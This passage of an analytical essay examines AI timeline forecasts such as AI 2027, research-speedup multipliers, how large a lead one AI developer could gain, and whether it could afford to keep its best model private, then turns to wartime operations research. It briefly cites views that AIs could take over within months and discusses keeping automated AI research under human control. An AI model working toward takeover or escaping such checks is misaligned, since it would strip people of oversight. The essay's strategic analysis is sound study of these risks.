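They then moved the dates back, and later forward twice. In July 2025 they added a note to *AI 2027* that changes to their model had pushed its median back by a year and a half. Around the end of the year they pushed the dates back further. They now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

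New evidence soon moved the forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), from the organisation where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that if METR is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

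That forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The AI Futures Project explained in August 2026 that it forecasts the fastest technically feasible pace, and so leaves out government intervention. This is a sensible way to forecast technology, but the revised dates therefore don't account for anything like the committee's vote to slow down.

Other people changed their minds in November too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also finds many sceptics.

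The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which put progress on measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August the figure was 70 to 90 per cent. Revenue grew slightly faster in 2025 than *AI 2027* had predicted, while AI sped up software research less than expected.

AI 2027's predictions about politics and competition have so far been less accurate than its predictions about what AI can do. The scenario has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, but the AI Futures Project judged the real gap between the top companies to be zero to two months. In the chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese leadership nationalises AI research and concentrates computing power at one enormous site. The AI Futures Project called this chapter "more of a miss", since it would probably have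 heard if China had done so. The scenario's largest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI, although the AI Futures Project suspects that it chose a poor survey to measure this. These are only a few predictions, and most of the scenario's events that would turn research into power happen in 2027 or later.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the major predictions in Aschenbrenner's essays as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction it rates as wrong is that open-source models would fade. That matters for the military argument because a good model that anyone can download helps rivals keep up, so the leader may have much less than two or three years to build its weapons.

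## How large a lead could automated AI research create, and would it last?

The top AI companies are months apart. The AI Futures Project put the gap at zero to two months, and Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for a couple of years. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also trail the best closed models by months. Such a short lead wouldn't let a company dominate its rivals in most industries, but it might in AI, because a company whose AI speeds up its research can get further ahead in capability even if its lead in time doesn't grow.

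### How two months could become eight years

The research multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than with human researchers alone. Algorithmic progress means finding better methods, so that the same computing power produces a more capable AI. At a multiplier of 10, a company makes ten months of ordinary progress every month.

Suppose that a follower retraces the leader's path exactly, L months later. The follower then lacks whatever the leader has discovered in the last L months. To measure that gap in months of human-pace progress, add up the leader's multiplier for each of those months. If the multiplier has a constant value m, the sum is simple:

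gap = m × L

When humans do all the research, the multiplier m is 1, and a two-month lead equals two months of research at the human pace. If m is 50, the same lead equals 100 months, or more than eight years.

The formula covers only algorithms. AI companies also make progress by using more computing power, and automating software research doesn't make chips arrive faster. AI 2027 attributes about half of current progress to algorithms and half to computing power. If algorithmic progress becomes 50 times faster and the other half continues at its usual speed, overall progress is about 25 times faster, and the two-month lead equals about four years of progress at the usual pace.

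The importance of a lead also depends on how much a year of progress achieves. In one of AI 2027's examples, ordinary research halves the cost of training a model of a given quality every year. A leader 100 months ahead would have halved the cost about eight more times than the follower, so it could spend $1 million to train a model that would cost the follower $320 million. But in the example, only five to ten halvings are possible before research runs into diminishing returns and physical limits. A leader with ten years of progress left to find, working at 50 times human speed, would find all of it in about ten weeks.

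The leader would then stop advancing while the follower caught up. With a two-month lead, the gap would stay at its full 100 months for less than two weeks and would be gone two months after the leader stopped. The leader might avoid this by inventing a new kind of AI or getting better chips. Otherwise it would have a few months to turn its lead into something lasting, and any weapons would have to be ready in that time.

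### The multipliers in AI 2027

OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and rises to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September.

These multipliers are small for the size of the workforce. In March, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. That is as much coding as 1.5 million people could do, but it makes algorithmic progress only four times faster. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, its superhuman AI researcher, thinking about 50 times as fast as humans, but the multiplier is still only about 50. The AIs have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and the number of chips limits how many experiments they can run. In June, OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run its AI researchers and 25 per cent for experiments.

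In August, China is two months behind OpenBrain, with a multiplier of 10. OpenBrain had that multiplier in June, so China is following OpenBrain's path much as the formula assumes. If OpenBrain's multiplier rose steadily from 10 to 25 over those two months, the gap is about 35 months of human-pace progress. If both sides then kept to their August speeds, the gap would widen by 15 months of such progress every month. China has half of OpenBrain's computing power, so it may fall more than two months behind.

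All of this is guesswork, and the forecasters think that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

### Would the loop speed up or fade?

Better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, which speeds up research. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. An intelligence explosion requires the speedup from better AI to outweigh this growing difficulty.

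The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a model that Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and colleagues have used to compare the two. They adapted it from the economics of growth. Let A be the AI's efficiency, meaning how much research labour it supplies per unit of computing power. Then:

increase in A per unit of time = k × Aʳ, where r = 1 + λ − β

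Here k is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if doubling their number doubles the pace of research, and lower if they get in one another's way or duplicate work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is greater than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. For example, with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time. With the two values swapped, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer, so the AI keeps improving but there is no explosion.

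The model assumes a fixed amount of computing power. It also assumes that the AI becomes more efficient without becoming more intelligent, so Ord regards it as something of a lower bound. But it has no separate term for experiments. If every experiment has to wait for chips, a million more AI researchers will add very little, which in this model means a low λ.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) may be among the strongest cases against an explosion. Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up an otherwise fast process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement in performance, for example in chess. The last objection depends on the scale used to measure performance. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a player's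 underlying strength, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. The other two objections don't depend on how intelligence is measured, and AI 2027 concedes a good deal to the one about slow steps.

Ord also objects to the most extreme forecasts, in which AI capability heads towards infinity by a particular date. These forecasts require the generation time, which is the time between one AI and the improved AI it helps to build, to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord thinks that very unlikely. In an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years. In practice, rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but designing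 a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. AI might greatly shorten each of these and still reach a minimum.

Ord therefore finds a different path plausible, in which growth speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles at a fast but steady exponential rate once the generation time stops falling, and finally levels off.

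This supports scepticism about dominance much less than it may seem to, because a leader doesn't need infinite capability to dominate. Ord notes that running research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the progress curve, would produce a decade of progress every year. He also notes that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

It is also hard to tell in advance which path AI is on. Under Ord's more general assumptions, no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth will explode, because slow growth now can be followed by faster growth later, and vice versa. If λ and β are close, small errors in measuring them would change the answer. Ord would like companies to be required to report their generation times, which they could at least measure directly.

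### How much faster is research already?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

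These success rates don't directly measure how much agents speed up research, but a rough calculation relates the two. Suppose research consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents did 46 per cent of them instantly while people did the rest at their usual speed. Research would then go 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). Longer tasks, failed attempts and slow experiments would all reduce this speed-up. Researchers might gain more than this by giving agents work that nobody would otherwise have had time for, though this can be expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

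METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate is closer to the input the formula requires. If algorithms account for half of ordinary progress and everything else ran at its usual speed, algorithmic progress would have to run at about three times its usual speed to double the total. A two-month lead would then equal six months of algorithmic progress at the usual rate, which is useful to a company selling AI but far short of eight years.

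For the multiplier to rise much further, AI will probably have to get better at choosing experiments. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* quotes *AI 2027*'s forecasters, who wrote that without this "we'd hit sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks". Learning as much from one experiment as others learn from two is in effect doubling the supply of chips.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code, so coding skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

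They also recruited 24 human experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, who worked with the same coding AI and the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

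That result looks like the start of an explosion, but Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they ignored chip time and compared only the final scores. Scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout. So the models have rapidly become quicker at matching a good human researcher's final result, while their ability to surpass it has kept growing at the same rate. An AI company would gain from both, but a lead of several years would presumably require discoveries well beyond what its rivals' researchers can make.

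Jaffe and Sherburn also put their efficiency trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. This raised the probability that better research taste alone would set off runaway growth from 51 to 88 per cent, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue and that single-chip tasks represent frontier work, although they deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers.

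They also gave every participant a problem, whereas real researchers have to choose one. AI seems to be worse at choosing problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with published papers by human researchers in the same fields, and the proposals fell well short. The agents were better at finding the directions a field was pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches.

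*IdeaTaste* rewards AI for agreeing with people, though, who don't always agree with one another. Anthropic built a test of research judgement from experienced researchers' choices between pairs of safety research proposals, and estimated that human researchers would agree with those choices 77 per cent of the time. An AI would also lose marks on *IdeaTaste* for a brilliant idea that no human had thought of, so *IdeaTaste* would be a poor way to detect a superhuman AI researcher. It is better evidence that present models haven't reached the human level.

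### How followers catch up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether anyone would get far enough ahead to dominate. They find it more plausible that a decisive strategic advantage would require a large gap, such as having AI at level 30 when rivals are at level 15. Many people, they say, instead imagine that some level of AI would give its owner this advantage even over rivals just one level below. To open up a large gap, the leader would have to pull ahead while its rivals were trying to catch up.

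Catching up is often easier than leading. A follower can see which approaches worked and avoid many of the failures, and some of the leader's ideas may already be public. In the *AI 2027* scenario, one of OpenBrain's breakthroughs lets an AI reason at length without writing its thoughts down as text, and Meta had published an early version of the idea in 2024. Unpublished ideas also leak. Many of OpenBrain's secrets in the scenario are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and its employees go to parties and share houses with people from competing companies.

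A follower can also train its model on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. This normally requires access to the leader's model, so the leader can make it much harder by keeping its best model for internal use. Rivals can still distil any older model the leader sells.

Theft avoids that problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level can withstand a state's highest-priority operations. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and doubt that any company could reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies use an employee's credentials to copy about 4 per cent of Agent-2 from each of 25 servers, and get the whole model out in under two hours. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

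But when research is very fast, a stolen model quickly goes out of date. At a multiplier of 50, a thief who needs a month to get the model working will by then be 50 months of human-pace progress behind. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February. By August it has the model running and has trained it further, but OpenBrain has moved on to Agent-3 and is planning Agent-4. China's research is also slower, mainly because it is short of computing power. A thief would have to steal repeatedly, or have a spy who keeps sending the latest ideas, to cancel out a large research multiplier.

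Rivals may also make the same discoveries without copying anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, found cryptographic weaknesses independently of each other. Companies with similar models working on similar problems should often make similar discoveries at around the same time. Simultaneous discovery does more to prevent a large lead than to end one, because it should happen less if one company's AI gets well ahead.

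Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of their arguments is conclusive, and they lower their estimate of the benefits of racing only modestly. Better algorithms could help to produce still better ones and create a large lead, and AI might help companies to secure their models. Rivals might also be unwilling to attack a leader's data centres, the other way the two expect them to keep a leader from getting too far ahead. I think their case is strong for a lead of a few months at today's speeds. It is much weaker at a multiplier of 50, when a rival could lose years of ground while still working out how to use what it had stolen.

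One response is that a decisive strategic advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI, and an intelligence explosion would make this harder because each new system would arrive before people had properly checked the last one. The leader could pause to check, but it would give up some of its lead. With a two-month lead and a multiplier of 50, a one-month pause would use up half the lead, equivalent to 50 months of progress at the human pace.

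## Could a project keep its best AI to itself and still pay for it?

A developer gains most from a research lead if it hasn't sold the same AI to its rivals. Cotra finds it plausible that the leading company could keep its most advanced AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that would threaten the US military. But research at this level costs tens of billions of dollars a year. Developers pay for it partly from sales and partly with money from investors, who expect much larger sales later.

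In AI 2027, OpenBrain pays for its best AI by selling older models. It releases Agent-1 in early 2026 and a version ten times cheaper late that year, then keeps Agent-2 for its own research. Real companies already hold back their newest models in a similar way, though for shorter periods.

### How long developers hold models back

Some delay is unavoidable, because a company has to test a model before selling it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In July 2025 it announced an experimental model that had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release any model that good at math for months.

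The main case of deliberate withholding is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began using an early version in late February 2026. In April the company announced the model but did not release it to the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their own software first. They received free credits at first and were to pay after that.

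This fell well short of hoarding, because only about six weeks passed between the model's first internal use and its announcement, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all build competing models, were among the first organisations to get access. But it does show that a company can keep its best model from most customers without immediately losing income. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 per cent in the quarter that began that April, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

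Six weeks matters little at today's pace, but at a research multiplier of 50 it equals about six years of algorithmic progress at the human pace. A company that kept to its present release schedule could therefore end up with a private model far ahead of the one it sells, without deciding to withhold anything. To address this gap, Cotra proposes that companies should have to sell any model they use internally.

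Developers also keep their methods secret when they sell a model. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Customers can therefore buy the results of the research without learning how to repeat it, although they can learn something through distillation.

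### Customers or research

At any given time, a chip can either serve customers, whose payments fund the next data centre, or run research, which may produce a better model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.286 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the computing went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which means Anthropic took in nearly seven dollars for each dollar it spent on serving them.

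These figures make a complete halt to sales look like a bad bargain. Suppose that research already had all the computing that customers did not use, about $6.5 billion worth. Handing over the customers' share as well would have increased research computing by 37 per cent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how much this would help:

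software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Anthropic would have given up all its revenue for 37 per cent more computing, which, with labour unchanged, gives about 15 per cent more progress (1.37^0.45 ≈ 1.15).

The bargain improves as AI gets better at research. If the research multiplier is already 50, raising it by 15 per cent adds seven and a half months of human-pace progress every month. Tadepalli points out that a company whose AI speeds up its researchers has a strong incentive to give them more chips.

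A company can divide its computing between internal work and customers, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July. If that is typical, a developer can use its best model internally on a large scale and still have plenty of chips for customers. Saving chips is a weaker reason to withhold a model than keeping rivals from using it, copying it or finding out what it can do.

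In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), two of AI 2027's co-authors, propose the opposite shift, moving computing from research to customers to slow AI down. In their example, a company uses 20 per cent of its computing to make AI more capable, instead of 66 per cent, and 51 per cent to serve customers. Companies would log what their chips were doing and publish totals, which would make it harder for one to turn quietly from selling AI to improving it.

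### OpenBrain's accounts and the real ones

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and $40 billion of computing costs. It therefore loses money even before paying its researchers, and it needs investors to make up the difference.

Anthropic's position is stronger. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and about $33 billion over the first nine months of the year. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing that quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. That is about what OpenBrain spends, but Anthropic's annualized revenue was about twice OpenBrain's. Anthropic still had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

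OpenAI's revenue is closer to the fictional figure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts it at an annual rate of more than $40 billion in August.

The larger difference is in what the companies have promised to spend. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $448 billion of that is due before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion.

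Anthropic owes much of this money regardless of how much its AI is used, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. The company told prospective investors that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." That would be hard to do while keeping its main product off the market for years.

### How long could either stop selling?

At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion. If it earned nothing and kept spending at that rate, the money would last about 25 months.

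That is too generous, because Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year (You). If that growth continued and its other costs stayed the same, the money would last about 13 months.

The same calculation is rougher for OpenAI. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That would cover about 21 months of expenses at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, but OpenAI has spent some of it since, and its own expenses may be higher.

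Even 13 months is several times as long as any top company's current lead. A company that expected to turn a few months' lead into a lasting one could afford to earn nothing while it tried. Six months without sales would cost Anthropic about $34 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Shareholders would have trouble stopping Anthropic from keeping its best AI to itself. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. An independent trust can choose a majority of the board, and the company has a legal duty to balance its investors' financial interests against a public benefit. The trust might intervene if it worried about what the founders were doing with the AI, but not to protect sales.

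Suppliers and lenders could do more to stop a company from keeping its best AI to itself. Anthropic rents most of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) notes that these companies also compete with Anthropic, which has warned that they could put their own needs first or learn about its plans from the computing it orders. They would notice if Anthropic stopped serving customers, and might not want to keep renting to it. A lender might also withdraw credit from a company that had given up its income, so some of the $146.6 billion might be unavailable when Anthropic needed it.

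A less drastic option is to sell last year's model, which works as long as it is roughly as good as what rivals are selling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth, about 47 per cent, partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. This is only one quarter, and the slowdown could have other causes, but the explanation is consistent with how customers buy. They pay for most of Anthropic's AI by usage and can quickly move their work elsewhere. A leader far enough ahead could sell a model that matched its rivals' best and keep a much stronger one. With a two-month lead at today's pace of progress, it could hold back only a slightly better model.

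### Would research be the best use of the AI?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work. They cite official estimates that privately funded research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Publicly funded research may have added as much again. Together, the two would account for only about a fifth of the 1.9 per cent annual growth in labour productivity. About half of that growth came from giving workers more equipment, buildings and other capital. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so an AI that could do any job would have a much larger market outside research than within it.

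They also doubt that AI will automate research long before other work. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The others require skills such as handling dangerous materials, using laboratory equipment and planning long studies. They expect that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will have taken over a great many ordinary jobs and the public will have noticed.

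Medical scientists are a poor comparison for AI researchers, who do nearly all their work on computers, but a better one for weapons researchers, who also have to build and test things. For AI research, Erdil and Barnett rely more on the shortage of chips for experiments. They think a software-only explosion is unlikely, though they admit that the evidence is poor.

Their argument about value can be correct without ruling out a secret project, because a government or company seeking power doesn't need to put its AI to the most profitable use. Research's average contribution to growth over 34 years doesn't measure what one weapon is worth in a war. A company also can't learn from the market for research labour what it would gain by getting further ahead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that automated AI research is the core of its business plan and that the company will lose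 to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

The argument is stronger against a long period of withholding. An AI that could do most office work would bring in enormous income if sold, so each month of keeping it private would cost the leader more than the month before. Any rival with an AI nearly as good could earn that income instead and spend it on chips. Epoch AI's case for broad automation is therefore also a reason to expect secrecy to get more expensive as AI improves.

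### The Manhattan Project

The United States built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project without selling anything to pay for it. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $1.9 billion, less than a quarter of one per cent of the country's output of more than $800 billion from 1942 to 1945. In its most expensive year, the project took about 0.4 per cent of that year's output.

The American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year. A project of the same relative size, 0.4 per cent, would have over $120 billion a year to spend, about three times Anthropic's computing bill in late 2026. By that measure, the federal government could pay for a leading AI developer that had no customers. The gap may soon narrow, because Anthropic's commitments due by the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year.

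The low percentage also depended on a very large economy. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, received about 4 per cent of the money. More than 80 per cent went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Because copper was scarce, it borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make electromagnets. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. A country with a tenth of America's output would have had to spend 4 per cent of that output in the peak year, and would also have needed a company that could do DuPont's work.

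The Manhattan Project is a good precedent for paying for a decisive weapon out of a small share of national output, but research was not most of its cost. An AI company has data centres in which its AI can do research. If that research produces a design for a new weapon, somebody still has to pay for production plants equivalent to Oak Ridge and Hanford, and none of the estimates of how long Anthropic's money would last includes that cost.

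### Who could do without customers

A rich state could keep its best AI to itself and fund it for years. It would have to find the money each year and either keep the legislature's support or hide the spending from most legislators, as Roosevelt's officials did with the Manhattan Project. It would also need chips. Private companies hold most of the best ones in the United States, and diverting chips that serve millions of paying customers would be hard to hide.

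Google might be able to keep its best AI to itself for longer than Anthropic or OpenAI could, because it has its own data centres and an advertising business to pay for them. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, though it also spends heavily on new data centres.

An independent developer depends much more on what its investors believe. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power for the most advanced AI. But investors have been funding companies whose sales are growing at record speed. They might accept several months without the best model on sale, especially if the company kept selling older ones and could show how far ahead it was. A company that needed several years to build factories and weapons would have to go back to selling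 its best AI or find a government to fund the work.

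## Has better analysis alone ever given governments power?

Better analysis might strengthen a government without new factories or weapons, and governments have tried it on a large scale. During the Second World War, British and American scientists developed operations research, which applies data and mathematics to improve the use of existing forces and equipment. After the war, American analysts moved on to systems analysis, which has a worse record. It compares the costs and effects of future weapons, forces and policies to recommend what to buy or do.

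### Depth charges

In 1941 German submarines, or U-boats, were sinking the ships that brought Britain food and fuel, and British aircraft could do little to hurt them. Aircraft attacked by dropping a line of depth charges, bombs that explode underwater. The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), reports that up to August 1941 about 1 per cent of attacks definitely sank the U-boat, 2.5 per cent probably did, and another 15 per cent caused some damage.

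Crews set the charges to explode at 100 to 150 feet because a U-boat could reach that depth in the time it took an aircraft to arrive overhead. On average, the aircraft arrived 50 seconds after the U-boat disappeared, as McCue explains in *Blackett's War*, a review of Stephen Budiansky's book of that name.

E. J. Williams, a physicist working for the RAF's Coastal Command, realised that the average U-boat was the wrong one to aim at, because in 50 seconds under water it could move sideways in any direction and the crew wouldn't know where to drop the charges. But in about 40 per cent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Williams estimated that such a U-boat was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been under for longer.

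Suppose a well-set charge was ten times as likely to sink a U-boat that was visible or newly submerged as one that had been under for longer. Then in every 100 attacks, the 40 on visible or newly submerged U-boats count for 400, and the other 60 count for 60. About 87 per cent of the potential sinkings (400 ÷ 460) were therefore near the surface, but the RAF had been setting its charges for the other 13 per cent. A charge was lethal only within about 15 to 20 feet, so one that exploded at 100 feet could sink nothing above 80 feet, and a surfaced U-boat reached down only about 16 feet. At 25 feet, the same charge would be lethal from 5 feet down to 45.

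HistoryNet describes an instant fivefold improvement when the setting changed. The official figures suggest a slower but larger rise: the share of attacks on visible U-boats that sank them went from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944. The RAF could not act on Williams's advice for most of a year, because it had no detonator that worked at 25 feet until July 1942. A more powerful explosive had arrived that April. Williams's section had pressed for one because the chance of catching a U-boat grew with the cube of the lethal radius, so a 20 per cent larger radius would produce about 73 per cent more sinkings (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). Analysis therefore explains a good part of the improvement, but not all of it.

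### Convoy size

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys escorted by warships. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, thought large convoys were dangerous. According to the history website Weapons and Warfare, it regarded about 40 ships as best and forbade more than 60. Its rule of thumb was three escorts, plus one for every ten merchant ships.

Patrick Blackett, a physicist who had fought at the Battle of Jutland, became the navy's director of operational research in January 1942. He noticed that the rule for assigning escorts did not fit the Admiralty's own belief about convoy size. Under the rule, three convoys of 20 ships would get five escorts each, or 15 in all, but a single convoy of 60 would get only nine. This made sense only if large convoys needed less protection per ship.

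Blackett's group then looked up the losses of the previous two years. Convoys of fewer than 40 ships, averaging 32, had lost 2.5 per cent of their ships. Larger convoys, averaging 54, had lost 1.1 per cent. That is about 0.8 ships per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so on average a large convoy lost no more ships than a small one, even though it had many more.

The explanation came later. U-boat commanders liked to slip through the ring of escorts and attack from inside, where there were always more targets than they could sink. Their success therefore depended mainly on getting through the ring, which was harder when the escorts were closer together. Merchant ships fill an area, while escorts guard its edge. If N ships sail in a square formation, a distance d apart, each side is about d√N long:

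perimeter ≈ 4d√N

With 25 ships in five rows of five, the perimeter is about 20d. With 100 ships in ten rows of ten, it is about 40d. Four times as many ships need a perimeter only twice as long.

Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, consider four convoys that merge and pool their escorts. The merged convoy has four times as many escorts but only twice the perimeter, so the escorts are twice as dense and a U-boat is half as likely to get through. If the U-boats make as many attacks as before, they sink half as many ships. They may also make fewer attacks, because there is one convoy to find instead of four, and a large convoy is only a little easier to spot.

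*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, part of a US Navy study, followed 114 convoys across the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943:

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Average ships sunk per convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

A ship in one of the largest convoys ran about a third of the risk of a ship in one of the smallest. This doesn't quite confirm the perimeter argument, because the largest convoys had hardly any more escorts. Their escorts were therefore further apart, and U-boats should have got through more often. Either something else protected these convoys or there were too few losses to be sure, as the navy's analysts conceded about their data on convoy size.

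Convoys also slowed ships down, because they had to wait in port for a convoy to form and then keep to its speed. In the American coastal trade in June 1943, ships in convoy carried 69 per cent of what they could have carried by sailing alone. The navy's analysts assumed monthly losses at sea of 4 per cent in convoy and 20 per cent outside it, and calculated that convoys would take six or seven months to overtake ships sailing alone in total cargo delivered. The right choice therefore depended on how long the war would last, which nobody could predict from shipping records.

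Blackett recommended large convoys after asking himself which size he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic in. After some weeks of argument, the Admiralty changed its orders in spring 1943, and convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing. McCue writes that losses then fell dramatically. But the Allies were also getting more escorts, more long-range aircraft and better radar. They sank 42 U-boats in May 1943 alone, and Germany temporarily withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic. It is hard to say how much of the fall in losses was due to larger convoys.

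### Why commanders took the advice

Neither idea was entirely new. Williams's point about surfaced U-boats had appeared in a paper of December 1939. Early in 1918 the navy had printed a mathematical analysis of convoy defence by Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life. According to *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, nobody acted on the analysis, and it lay in the Admiralty's vaults until after the Second World War.

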